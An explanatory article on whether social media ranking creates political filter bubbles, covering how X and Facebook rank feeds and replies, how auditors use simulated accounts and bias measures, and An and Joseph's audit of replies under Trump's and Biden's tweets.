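# Whether social media algorithms create filter bubbles: separating users' choices from platform ranking in audits

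## What the filter bubble claim says and how a feed is put together

A filter bubble forms when a platform's personalised ranking, and not only a person's own choices, narrows what that person sees online towards their own political side. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase around 2010. Social media users mostly see political posts that suit their side, and the dispute is over whether this comes from whom they follow and what they click, or from the software that picks and orders the posts.

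### Pariser's claim and its neighbours

Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) starts with Google, which began customising search results for each user in December 2009. Pariser, then board president of the American campaign group MoveOn.org, took this as a symptom of a much larger turn to personalisation. In a passage that the magazine Outlook Business ran as *Cause for Concern*, he argued that websites extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like, creating a separate world of information for each user.

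Pariser granted that people had always favoured media that suited them, but he thought the filter bubble was new in three ways. First, each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. Second, the bubble is invisible, because Google does not tell users who it thinks they are. Third, people do not choose to enter it. Someone who turns on Fox News chooses a channel and knows roughly which way its editors lean, but users of a personalised feed have not chosen how it selects what they see.

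Pariser's idea grew out of a change he noticed on his own Facebook page. He told Democracy Now! that he had gone out of his way to befriend conservatives because he wanted to hear what they were thinking, and that one morning they had disappeared from his page. He told the New Statesman that Facebook was showing him updates only from friends who shared his politics. He still saw both sides on Twitter, which then made few personalised decisions and where, he said, "I get to choose." This is weak evidence, because he had no record of what the missing friends had posted, and Facebook may well have inferred from his own clicks that he cared less about them. Still, he was attempting the right comparison, between what one person sees under two different systems.

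His complaint was also wider than party politics. In The Marginalian's 2011 interview, *The Filter Bubble*, he argued that a Like is a poor proxy for what people want to see and a worse one for what they need to see, such as news of the war in Afghanistan. A feed can fail in that way without favouring a political side. Research on politics took up the narrower claim. An and Joseph (2020), in *An analysis of replies to Trump's tweets*, describe a political filter bubble as a state in which people on the right meet only others on the right, and likewise on the left. They call the bubble algorithmically curated when algorithms enforce and encourage this. Hardly any feed would meet this definition if "only" is taken literally, so it is more useful to ask how much a feed separates the two sides.

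An and Joseph use "echo chamber" as another name for the filter bubble, but the two are worth separating because they have different causes. An echo chamber forms when people gather with others like themselves. A Democrat who follows forty Democrats and reads their posts newest first is in one, even though no ranking algorithm has shaped the feed. Selective exposure is people choosing agreeable material from what is available, as when a Democrat follows both parties but opens only the Democrats' posts. A comment in Discover on Pariser's TED talk promptly noted that people tend to pick information that fits their existing views, and that the problem is not entirely new.

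There is no sharp boundary between selective exposure and the filter bubble. Suppose a Democrat who never opens Republican posts stops seeing them. The platform removed the posts, but it did so because of that person's clicks. People disagree about whether to attribute this to the user or to the platform, and measurement alone can't resolve the disagreement.

### The claim as a comparison

The filter bubble claim is testable if it means that the same person, following the same accounts, would see a more mixed feed under a different ranking.

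In symbols, let *S*(*F*, *E*, *R*) be the share of co-partisan posts (posts that agree with the user's own party) in a feed. *F* is the set of accounts the user follows, *E* is the user's past engagement, meaning clicks, likes, reposts, replies and watching time, and *R* is the ranking. The filter bubble claim is then

*S*(*F*, *E*, *R* of the platform) − *S*(*F*, *E*, *R* of the alternative) > 0

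for users on both sides. Only *R* changes between the two terms. A contrast between a Democrat's feed and a Republican's feed does not test this, however stark it looks, because the two people differ in *F* and *E* as well. Researchers therefore often use simulated accounts, which they run themselves to record what a platform shows to a user of a given kind.

The size of any effect depends on the baseline, which is the alternative ranking a researcher chooses for comparison. The most familiar baseline is the chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. X, formerly Twitter, still offers one as its Following timeline, according to its *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*.

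### Three findings that share a name

News coverage and some research use "filter bubble" for at least three different results. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Each feed has a score from −1 (everything leans left) to +1 (everything leans right), and the example compares a left-leaning and a right-leaning user under the baseline and three possible rankings.

| Feed | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
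|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Ranking that narrows | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Ranking that tilts right | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Ranking that favours hostile posts | −0.5, angrier | +0.5, angrier |

Only the ranking that narrows produces a filter bubble. The ranking that tilts right has a partisan tilt, meaning that it shifts feeds towards one party for users of every leaning, and it makes the left-leaning user's feed more mixed. Because the right-leaning user's feed moves to +0.7 under both rankings, a researcher who looked only at right-leaning users could not distinguish a filter bubble from a partisan tilt.

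Real rankings may produce both a tilt and a narrowing. Suppose the left-leaning user moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and the right-leaning user from +0.5 to +0.9. The shifts are −0.1 and +0.4. The tilt is their average, +0.15, and the narrowing is half the distance between them, 0.25.

Hostility is a separate problem from narrowing, and reducing one can worsen the other. In July 2026, X began showing people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies, which made the reply section feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). If friends tend to share a user's politics, this change could make replies both friendlier and more one-sided.

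### How a platform makes a feed

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four usual stages in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then selects candidates using light computation, because there can be billions of items. Next, it scores each candidate for this user in this context. Finally, it adjusts the order for other goals, such as not repeating one source too often. The candidate pool is everything the platform could have shown at that moment, and ranking means selecting and ordering items from that pool.

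X released the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and updated it in May. According to X (2026), the pool has two main sources. In-network posts are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and out-of-network posts come from all other accounts. X finds out-of-network posts by similarity. It turns the user's features and engagement history into a string of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. The out-of-network part of the pool is therefore already personalized before any scoring begins.

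X then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A model built on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on every remaining post. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

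score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the highest-scoring posts.

No step in X's account of its system uses the user's party as an input. If the ranking narrows what people see, it most likely does so through engagement, because people react to their own side's posts and the model learns the pattern. But engagement doesn't have to favour a person's own side, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the ranking weights each kind of reaction. X's description gives the formula without the weights, so the example here uses invented ones: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a block.

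- A joke from the user's own side has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block. It scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28.
- A provocation from the other side has a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a block. It scores 0.02 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.32, and goes first.

If the weight on replies is halved, the joke scores 0.23 and the other post 0.07, so the same user with the same history now sees the co-partisan post first. A feed that maximises engagement therefore does not necessarily create a filter bubble. It might instead produce cross-partisan quarrels by showing people posts from the opposing party that they are likely to answer. The weights can also change. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that Musk called the new algorithm "dumb" and promised new code every four weeks, so an audit of X describes the platform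 only on the dates of that audit.

Facebook works similarly. For recommended posts, Meta gathers public content, predicts how a user will respond and orders the posts accordingly. The predictions listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* include how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like, share or screenshot it. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), friends, joined groups and followed public accounts supplied 49.6% of views in the American Feed between April and June 2026, excluding advertisements. Recommendations from sources the user had no connection to supplied 36.6%, and events and other minor products supplied most of the rest.

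These figures cover all posts, and the split may differ for political ones. Still, they show how much Facebook has changed since Pariser complained that friends had gone missing from his feed. More than a third of views are now of posts from accounts the user never chose, and under Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* those recommendations may include politics.

### Replies are ranked too

Ordering also matters in the replies beneath a post, which can number more than 100,000 when the post is popular. An and Joseph illustrate the worry with Donald Trump's tweets. Democrats might always see negative replies beneath them, while Republicans always see cheering replies beneath the same tweets.

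X builds the reply list much as it builds the feed. X's *Conversations Recommendations* describes a store of up to 3,200 recent replies per conversation. In larger conversations, a search model supplies its top 800. Other models then predict likes, replies, reposts and negative reactions, and X tunes the weights on those predictions to maximise the minutes people spend active on the site. X also applies a fixed order to the scored replies, with replies from accounts the viewer follows and replies the original author has answered first, then those from verified accounts, then everyone else's. Readers can instead sort by newest or most liked, neither of which is personalised.

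The rule about followed accounts has nothing to do with politics, yet if a Republican follows mostly Republicans, it will put Republican replies on top. Facebook has a similar rule, which may put comments by the viewer, their friends and the post's author first. It scores other comments partly on relevance and general popularity, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*.

### Where the user acts and where the platform acts

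In principle, users' choices are easy to separate from the platform's. Users follow accounts and react to posts, and the platform suggests accounts, selects posts and orders them. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes posts from friends, groups and followed pages as "content you've chosen to see". Users did choose those sources, but an AI system delivers the posts, and someone who follows a hundred people has not chosen which ten of them appear in the feed on a given morning.

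The two kinds of action also affect each other. Following an account adds it to the in-network pool and can change the out-of-network pool too. In 2023, Twitter said it found posts from strangers by looking at what the accounts a user follows had engaged with. Clicks also change the predictions used to order later posts.

Platforms often prompt even what looks like the user's most deliberate act, following an account. X suggests accounts during sign-up, in the timeline and on profile pages. It ranks them by how likely the user is to follow and engage with them, according to its *Account Recommendations*. *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter* reports that more than one in eight new connections on Twitter in the 2010s came directly from such suggestions. Most follows came from elsewhere, but the platform still partly shaped users' follow lists.

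Ranking may also affect what people write in the first place. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. If so, a chronological feed on a platform with engagement ranking doesn't show what people would see in a world without ranking, because the people posting had the ranked feed in mind.

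Researchers are divided among three positions. The first is that users' choices explain most of the one-sidedness in feeds, and ranking adds little once the accounts they follow are held fixed. The second is that ranking adds a partisan tilt that users' follows cannot account for. The third is that ranking changes users' choices, so the follows and clicks that others attribute to users partly result from ranking.

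## How auditors build simulated accounts and measure partisan exposure

Each of the three positions is a claim about what would happen to a feed if one factor changed and everything else stayed the same. Auditors test these claims with simulated accounts, varying one factor and holding fixed whatever else they can.

### Choosing whom the accounts follow

In the simplest design, the accounts are all new, behave the same way and differ only in their follow pattern, the set of accounts they follow. In the notation of the filter bubble claim, the auditor varies *F* and holds *E* constant. To isolate ranking, the auditor also needs a baseline, such as the same account's chronological feed.

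Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 simulated accounts on X in October and November 2024. The accounts collected their feeds but never liked, clicked or replied. If left-leaning and right-leaning accounts had reacted to different posts, the audit could not have separated the effect of their follows from the effect of their reactions. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, gave each account a persona with an age, city, education and political type. The language model GPT-4o then decided whether that persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. These accounts behave more like people, but *E* varies along with *F*.

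Auditors can choose which accounts a simulated user follows in several ways. One is to base the list on a real group. An active Democrat among the people who replied to Donald Trump's tweets typically followed 638 accounts, so An and Joseph had their simulated active Democrat follow the 638 accounts most popular with that group. The resulting list is a composite that probably matches no real person's. Towards Data Science's *How we Audited Twitter’s Timeline Curation Algorithm* describes copying individuals instead. The auditors sampled 10,000 followers of members of Congress, found eight communities among them, and copied the real follow list, quirks included, of the most central user in each.

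Ye and colleagues had each left-leaning account follow Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, the House Democrats, the Senate Democrats and ten news outlets, seven centre-left and three further left. The right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent figures and outlets on the right. These lists give a clear political signal of similar strength on both sides, but they leave out the sport, music and friends that fill most people's lists.

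The remaining approach starts each account with one follow and lets the list grow. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020) describes 15 automated Twitter accounts in five groups. Each group started with a different news source, ranging from left to right, and all 15 accounts then acted at random under the same rules. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, started each of 20 accounts with a candidate in a close 2022 Senate race. Twice a day, each account followed up to six more accounts. Half of the simulated accounts chose from people retweeted by the accounts they already followed, and half chose from Twitter's suggestions. Of the 18 accounts with complete data, five ended up with left-leaning networks, five with right-leaning ones and eight with neutral ones, although all had started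 with a partisan politician.

Growth of this kind looks natural, but it lets the platform influence *F*. The same problem affects the audit by Morosini and colleagues, whose agents chose their first follows from X's page of suggested accounts. Anyone who thinks ranking changes users' choices will object that the platform has already partly shaped the follow pattern in such an audit, and therefore any chronological feed built from it.

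### Checking that the platform has noticed

A simulated account's follows can fail to register with the platform, even when the auditor chooses the right accounts to follow. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that following someone through TikTok's web interface did not seem to work, even for accounts that weren't bots. Data obtained under European data protection law also suggested that TikTok's recommender may not have used likes and follows in some of the audit's scenarios. A finding of no personalisation under those conditions would not be evidence about how TikTok ranks content.

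Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, checked whether TikTok was recommending partisan videos to each simulated account before measuring anything else. In a pilot, their accounts watched many partisan videos, but TikTok's recommendations barely changed. They then had each account search for partisan channels by name and watch 50 videos a day for three days. They kept an account only if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and more of those videos leaned toward its assigned side than toward the other. Seventeen of 20 accounts passed, some after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right.

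This check is useful, but Yan and Wu dropped the accounts that TikTok hadn't sorted by party, so their results describe only users whom TikTok has sorted. The effect for everyone else may be smaller.

### Accounts that follow nobody

Most audits include control accounts with no political signal. In Ye and colleagues' audit, 30 accounts followed nobody, so all the posts in their feeds were out-of-network, compared with 56% to 62% for the other groups. If accounts like these see mostly Republican posts, their follows can't be the reason. Auditors can therefore use them to detect a partisan tilt, which should appear even for a user the platform has no information about.

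Blank accounts are less useful for showing what the platform would look like without ranking, because X still has to choose what to show them. They also aren't completely blank, since X made every new account pick at least three interests. Ye and colleagues had a program choose these at random. They also ran 30 balanced accounts, which followed moderate outlets from both sides and both presidential candidates. An and Joseph used one control account that followed nobody and another that followed only Trump, to test the effect of following a single politician.

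### Twins, timing and order

Two people who type the same query at the same moment can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, described why this happened on search engines in 2012 and 2013. The index changes by the minute, data centres hold slightly different copies, results depend on location, and companies run constant experiments on their users. Google also carried over context from one search to the next for about ten minutes, so a search for "hawaii" followed by one for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters brought up the shop's branches in Hawaii.

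Their remedy was to run all searches in lock-step, send them to the same data centre from neighbouring internet addresses, and wait 11 minutes between queries. They then added a twin, an account set up identically to one of the others. Whatever differences remain between the twins are noise, so the estimate of personalisation is

personalisation = difference(test account, control) − difference(control, its twin)

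Real users' Google results differed from a fresh account's 11.7 percentage points more often than two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. Without subtracting the differences between fresh accounts, the audit would have counted that noise as personalisation.

The order of results varies by chance more than which results appear. When Hannák and colleagues ran identical browsers side by side, the two received almost exactly the same set of results, with an overlap of 0.998 out of 1. Their agreement on order, measured by a rank correlation that reaches 1 for identical lists, was only 0.88. An auditor who finds posts in different orders on two accounts therefore needs to run at least one identical copy of an account, to see how much the order varies by chance, before interpreting the difference.

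With enough accounts, every member of a group can serve as a twin for the others. Yan and Wu compared comment lists from nine left-leaning accounts, eight right-leaning ones and five untrained controls, which gave 231 pairs per video. They ranked the pairs from most to least alike and computed

*R* = (mean rank of between-group pairs − mean rank of within-group pairs) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1)/4)

where *N* is the number of accounts in the comparison. Take two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts, which make six pairs. If the two within-group pairs are the most alike, they have ranks 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The four between-group pairs have ranks 3 to 6, with a mean of 4.5. The difference is 3, the divisor is also 3, and *R* is 1, meaning complete separation. If group membership makes no difference, *R* is around 0.

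On 15 April 2025, Yan and Wu found nearly the same top ten comments for every account, whatever its politics, but the order of those comments varied more. *R* was close to 0 for most videos but exceeded 0.25 for more than a quarter of them. A script that recorded only which comments appeared would not have captured this variation.

Timing needs similar care because a feed shows different news at nine in the morning than at noon. An and Joseph had all six accounts open each tweet at about the same time, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes after it was posted, and collected a much larger set of replies months later. Duskin and colleagues recorded an account's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the same session. Morosini and colleagues ran eight sessions a day at random times, four for each feed. Random timing doesn't remove differences caused by changing news, but it keeps them from favouring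 either feed over several weeks. It's a weaker method for any single day, including the day of the 2024 presidential election, when their study began.

Auditors record position because people mostly look at the top. Towards Data Science cites a study of Facebook in which people clicked the first item about 20% of the time and the 40th about 5%. Ye and colleagues built this into their measure with a weight that declines down the feed. For a feed of 500 posts, the weight at position *r* is

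*p*(*r*) = 1.009 × e^(−0.0120 × *r*)

The first post gets a weight of almost 1 and the 100th about 0.30. The auditors chose the curve so that the top 20% of posts would receive 70% of the attention. That figure comes from research on TikTok and YouTube, where the top 20% of an account's videos collect more than 70% of its views. Attention may not be spread across positions in a feed the way views are spread across videos, so the curve is an assumption. It's also quite flat, since the 40th post keeps 63% of the first post's weight, whereas clicks on Facebook had fallen to a quarter by that point.

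### Scoring authors and scoring words

To measure whether a feed leans left or right, an auditor must score every item in it. Source scoring bases the score on who wrote the item. An and Joseph had the party registrations of 502,956 Twitter users and trained a statistical model to predict party from the accounts those users followed. The model was right for 79.8% of users it had not been trained on, compared with 63.3% for guessing "Democrat" every time. They then applied it to everyone whose replies appeared.

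Duskin and colleagues scored authors by their retweets rather than their follows. An author who retweeted left-leaning influential accounts more than 80% of the time scored −1, and one who did the same with right-leaning influential accounts scored +1. The researchers avoided follows because Twitter's limits on data requests made it impractical to collect everyone's follow lists, and because retweets showed which side a person was actively supporting during the election, whereas a follow may be years old.

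All such scores are proxies for an author's politics, and the difference can matter. In the audit that Towards Data Science describes, an account's label depended on which communities followed it. Barack Obama and Donald Trump were both labelled "bipartisan" because people on both sides followed them. That label is reasonable for studying whose posts reach whom, but it is a poor description of Trump's views.

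Content scoring is based on a post's words, regardless of who wrote it. An and Joseph trained a text classifier on about 316,000 replies to Trump, half from registered Democrats and half from registered Republicans. From the text alone, it identified the sender's party 71% of the time, and a separate model for replies to Joe Biden was right 75% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable because a reply such as "wow" doesn't indicate the sender's party.

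Auditors now often use a general language model to label political content. Yan and Wu gave GPT-4o each TikTok comment along with the description of its video, because the comments are short and full of pronouns ("he's finished" is unclear without knowing who "he" is). They tested it on 100 comments they had both labelled by hand. It was right on 84, and it agreed with their final labels about as well as the two researchers had agreed with each other before settling their differences. Morosini and colleagues checked their labels against 200 hand-labelled tweets. They instructed their model that naming a politician isn't enough to make a post left-leaning or right-leaning, and that a post about the election result without a clear stance is neutral.

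Source and content scores can disagree without either being wrong. A Republican who attacks Trump has a right-leaning source score but may write left-leaning text, and a Democrat's holiday photo has a left-leaning source score but no political content. To measure how often the two disagree, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, had ten people judge each of 881 political tweets without seeing who wrote it. Strongly partisan text matched the author's inferred leaning about three-quarters of the time or more, but weakly partisan text had little or no relationship to it. An auditor with only source scores therefore can't tell whether a ranking that shows a Democrat more posts by Democrats is also showing more Democratic arguments.

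### Separating the pool from the ranking

Kulshrestha and colleagues also developed a way to measure how much of a result's slant existed before the platform ranked anything. They applied it to Twitter search, which first selects all tweets containing the search terms (the candidate pool), then ranks them and shows the top ones.

Each item *i* has a score *s*ᵢ. Their scale runs from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic, so positive numbers here mean left-leaning. The input bias of a query is the plain average over all *n* items in the pool:

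input bias = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

It is what a user would see, on average, if the platform picked at random from the pool. For the output, they wanted items near the top to count for more. They took the average score of the top item, then of the top two, then of the top three, and so on down to rank *r*, and averaged those averages:

*B*(*k*) = average score of the top *k* items

output bias = (*B*(1) + *B*(2) + … + *B*(*r*)) ÷ *r*

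ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Suppose a pool has only five tweets and the platform shows all of them, in this order:

| Rank | Score of the tweet | Average score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The input bias is the average of the five scores, +0.10, so the pool leans slightly Democratic. The output bias is the average of the last column, −0.9 ÷ 5 = −0.18. The ranking bias is −0.18 − 0.10 = −0.28. Ordering alone turns a Democratic-leaning pool into a Republican-leaning page for a user who reads from the top.

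In a list of five tweets, the formula gives the top tweet 46% of the total weight and the last tweet 4%. On a page of 20, the top tweet gets 18% and the last gets 0.25%. Other weights would give different results, and no one choice is uniquely right. The weights add up to 1, so a random order produces a ranking bias of zero on average. A single random order can still produce a bias well away from zero, so one page of results is weak evidence.

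In practice the pool is far larger than the page, so the ranking bias reflects both which tweets the platform selects and how it orders them. An auditor can separate these effects by taking the unweighted average of the tweets on the page. The difference between that average and the pool's average comes from selection, and the rest of the ranking bias comes from order.

### What 25 searches showed in December 2015

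Kulshrestha and colleagues ran 25 queries on Twitter between 14 and 21 December 2015, a week with both a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. Seventeen were candidates' names and eight were debate phrases or hashtags. They saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes. For the pool of tweets to be ranked, they collected every matching tweet that Twitter's public data stream supplied, more than 8.2 million from 1.88 million users. They scored the political leaning of authors rather than the text of tweets, comparing the topics of the accounts each author followed with the typical interests of known Democrats and known Republicans. This method got the party right for 86% of the Democratic senators and 98% of the Republican senators it could score.

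| Queries | Pool | Results shown | Added by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates (3) | +0.38 | +0.52 | +0.14 |
| Republican candidates (14) | +0.07 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Democratic debate (4) | +0.35 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| Republican debate (4) | +0.28 | +0.32 | +0.04 |

For three of the four groups, most of the lean was already in the pool of tweets before ranking. Twitter's users leaned Democratic, and a random sample of all tweets scored +0.3. For a Bernie Sanders search, the pool scored +0.55 and the ranked results scored +0.71, so ranking added 0.16.

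The Republican candidates are the exception. People who tweeted about them leaned slightly Democratic, but the top results leaned Republican. For Jeb Bush, the ranking moved the score from +0.09 to −0.31. Popularity may explain this shift without any political intervention by Twitter. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46, close to the −0.40 of Twitter's own ranking. The most popular tweets about Bush mostly came from Republicans, so a ranking that rewards popularity would put them first.

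The query "Donald Trump" showed a different pattern again. Its pool scored +0.19 and its results +0.29, so the ranking gave even more room to Democratic-leaning authors, many of whom were mocking Trump. Query wording also affected the results, which scored +0.53 for "republican debate" and +0.31 for "rep debate", although the pool for "rep debate" was more Democratic.

The researchers searched without logging in so that the results would not depend on who was asking. A ranking that is the same for everyone can't narrow one person's view towards that person's side, so these results don't show a filter bubble. They don't show a uniform partisan tilt either, since the ranking pushed some queries left and others right. A Republican who mostly searched for Republican candidates would often have seen Republican authors, but because of the choice of query and the popularity of the tweets. The findings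 cover only Twitter's search page in one week of 2015, though the method is still in use.

The method is harder to apply to a feed because outsiders can't see the whole pool of posts the platform could show. For posts from followed accounts, the chronological feed is a decent substitute. Towards Data Science reports that measures such as the share of posts with links came out the same whether the auditors used all tweets from followed accounts or only the latest 50. For posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, there is no public list to compare with. Ye and colleagues used their balanced accounts as the baseline for these posts, which shows how recommendations differ between kinds of users but not what X had available to recommend.

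### How labelling errors shrink a gap

A classifier that is right 71% of the time sounds adequate, and for many purposes it is. But its errors make every partisan gap look smaller than it really is. Suppose a classifier labels each post as Democratic or Republican and is right with probability *a* for both parties. If the true Republican share of a feed is *p*, the auditor will measure

measured share = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *p*

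The first part is the same for every feed, so it cancels when the auditor compares two of them:

measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

With *a* = 0.71, the multiplier is 0.42. If a Republican account's feed is 55% Republican and a Democratic account's feed is 45% Republican, the auditor measures 52.1% and 47.9%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 4.2. Collecting more posts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10, because the shrinkage is systematic and doesn't average out.

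The same 10-point gap would appear as 5.0 points at 75% accuracy, 6.0 at about 80% and 6.8 at 84%. This affects comparisons between source and content scores. If an audit reports a gap of 6 points by source and 4 by content, it's tempting to conclude that what people read is more mixed than whom they read. With An and Joseph's accuracy figures, a true gap of 10 points on both measures could produce roughly that pattern. (They averaged probabilities instead of counting labels, so the exact multiplier for their study differs, but the direction is the same.)

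An auditor can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by 2*a* − 1, but this requires knowing the accuracy *a* well, and auditors often don't. If a check on 100 comments finds 84% accuracy, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. A measured gap of 5 points could then mean a true gap of about 6 to 9 points.

Measurement error is worse if the classifier recognises one party's posts better than the other's. Suppose it correctly labels 82% of Republican posts and 60% of Democratic ones. The multiplier is still 0.42, but the classifier would label 61% of a balanced feed Republican, and an auditor might report a partisan tilt that doesn't exist. This bias cancels out if the auditor compares two feeds labelled by the same classifier, so differences from a baseline are more trustworthy than estimates of a single feed's lean.

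### Why the account is the unit

Audits collect many posts from a small number of accounts. Duskin and colleagues recorded 90,544 tweets from 18 accounts. All the tweets in one account's feed depend on the same follow list and history, so the 90,544 tweets are not independent observations of how Twitter treats left-leaning and right-leaning users. If an account happened to follow an unusually angry senator early on, thousands of the tweets in its feed will reflect that.

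The standard formula for clustered samples gives a sense of the damage. With *m* posts per account and a correlation of ρ between posts from the same account, the effective sample is

effective number of posts = total posts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Duskin and colleagues had about 5,030 tweets per account. If tweets from the same account had a correlation of even 0.05 (an invented figure), the 90,544 tweets would provide as much information about the average account as 359 independent ones. Doubling the number of accounts would double that 359, but doubling the length of the study would barely change it.

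They dealt with this by averaging tweets within each session and using a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each account has its own typical level. Because each account supplied both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, comparing the two largely cancelled out the account's quirks. This is a strong design for so few accounts. As they describe it, though, the model doesn't include variation between accounts in the effect of ranking. If ranking affects some follow patterns more than others, the reported uncertainty may be too small.

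The unit of analysis should be whatever the auditor assigned the treatment to. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts and got 826 running, but those accounts shared just 14 personas. The researchers varied stated age from account to account, so they treated the account as the unit when testing whether X responds to age. Politics varied only from persona to persona, so when testing whether X treats left-leaning and right-leaning users differently, they resampled whole personas to get their margins of error. They averaged within each account first so that an account that ran for 20 days wouldn't outweigh one that ran for ten.

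Even a very small audit can provide evidence of an effect that appears in every account. Towards Data Science defends its use of eight accounts by noting that all eight showed the same main effects, such as fewer links in the algorithmic feed. That argument is fair. If ranking had no effect and each account were equally likely to go either way, all eight would show fewer links only once in 256 tries. The evidence for differences between the parties is weaker. There are 70 ways to divide eight accounts into two groups of four, so even a perfect split between left and right would arise by chance once in 70 tries. With two accounts on each side, as An and Joseph had, there are only six ways, so a perfect split would arise by chance once in six tries. Thousands of tweets can show precisely what those four accounts saw, but not whether four other accounts with the same politics would have seen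 the same.

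## The case that users' choices explain most of it: replies under politicians' posts

Replies beneath politicians' posts offer good evidence for the view that users' choices explain most of the one-sidedness. Two people's feeds can differ simply because the people they follow write about different things, but everyone who opens a post draws on the same pool of replies. When a Democrat and a Republican open the same post by Donald Trump, the same thousands of replies are available to both, and only the selection and order can differ.

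In the summer of 2020, An and Joseph audited these replies on Twitter under posts by Trump and his election opponent, Joe Biden. Democratic and Republican accounts saw different replies, and An and Joseph attributed most of the difference to whom the accounts followed. Their numbers are out of date, since Twitter has become X and changed how it ranks replies, but their reasoning still applies to any platform that favours followed accounts.

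### Six accounts that differed only in their follows

An and Joseph used a panel of about 1.5 million Twitter users whom they had matched to American voter records by name and location. Of these, 90,279 had replied to at least one Trump post between January 2018 and July 2020. The 1,794 most active repliers wrote half of the panel's replies to Trump, and the other 88,485 wrote the rest. An and Joseph then split both groups by party, which gave four types of replier.

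An and Joseph built four simulated accounts, each following the accounts most popular with one type of user: 638 for the active Democrat, 427 for the less active Democrat, 425 for the active Republican and 388 for the less active Republican. They added two controls, one following nobody and one following only Trump. They modelled the four accounts on people who had replied to Trump because those people had almost certainly opened the page where replies appear.

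A script saved up to ten replies from the top of each page. In May and June 2020 it did this for 120 posts by Trump and 80 by Biden, five times in the first 50 minutes after each post went up. In August it went through 9,713 posts by Trump and 2,556 by Biden, some of them more than two years old.

An and Joseph averaged the source scores of the replies shown to each account to get its source bias, and averaged the content scores to get its content bias. Both scores are probabilities that a Republican wrote the reply, so a source bias of 0.4 means that about four in ten of the people replying were probably Republicans.

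### One reply in ten

Ten minutes after a post, the accounts saw similar replies, and only the less active Republican's page differed significantly from the others. After 50 minutes, Democratic and Republican accounts saw significantly different replies under both politicians' posts, and they still did in the August collection.

For example, replies by Scott Presler, a conservative activist, appeared fairly often for all six accounts at ten minutes. At 50 minutes, and again in August, they appeared often for the Republican accounts and almost never for the Democratic or control accounts. But replies by Jeff Tiedrich, a liberal critic of Trump, appeared often for all six.

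Most of the differences were small. Under Biden's posts, even in the most extreme comparison, Democratic accounts were only 1% to 2% more likely than Republican ones to see a reply from a Democrat, or one that read like a Democrat's. Under Trump's posts, the gap reached about 10%, between the less active Democrat and the active Republican, and was about the same whether measured by who wrote the reply or by how it read. An and Joseph thought only the Trump gap was large enough to matter in practice.

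The scores are probabilities, so these figures are most naturally read as percentage points. On a page of ten replies, a gap of 10 points means the Democrat sees one more Democratic reply than the Republican does. A gap of 1 or 2 points means one more Democratic reply every five to ten pages.

An and Joseph then separated replies from accounts the simulated account followed from all other replies. Followed accounts wrote between 9.0% and 10.1% of the replies shown to the four partisan accounts, or roughly one reply per page. That one reply differed drastically between the two parties' pages. Across the other nine, the gap under Trump's posts fell to 2% or 3%.

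### Why An and Joseph credit the follows

According to its help page in 2020, Twitter considered two things when ranking a reply higher: whether the post's author had answered it and whether the reader followed the person who wrote it. The second factor alone would put Republican replies on the simulated Republicans' pages, even if Twitter neither knew nor guessed anyone's politics.

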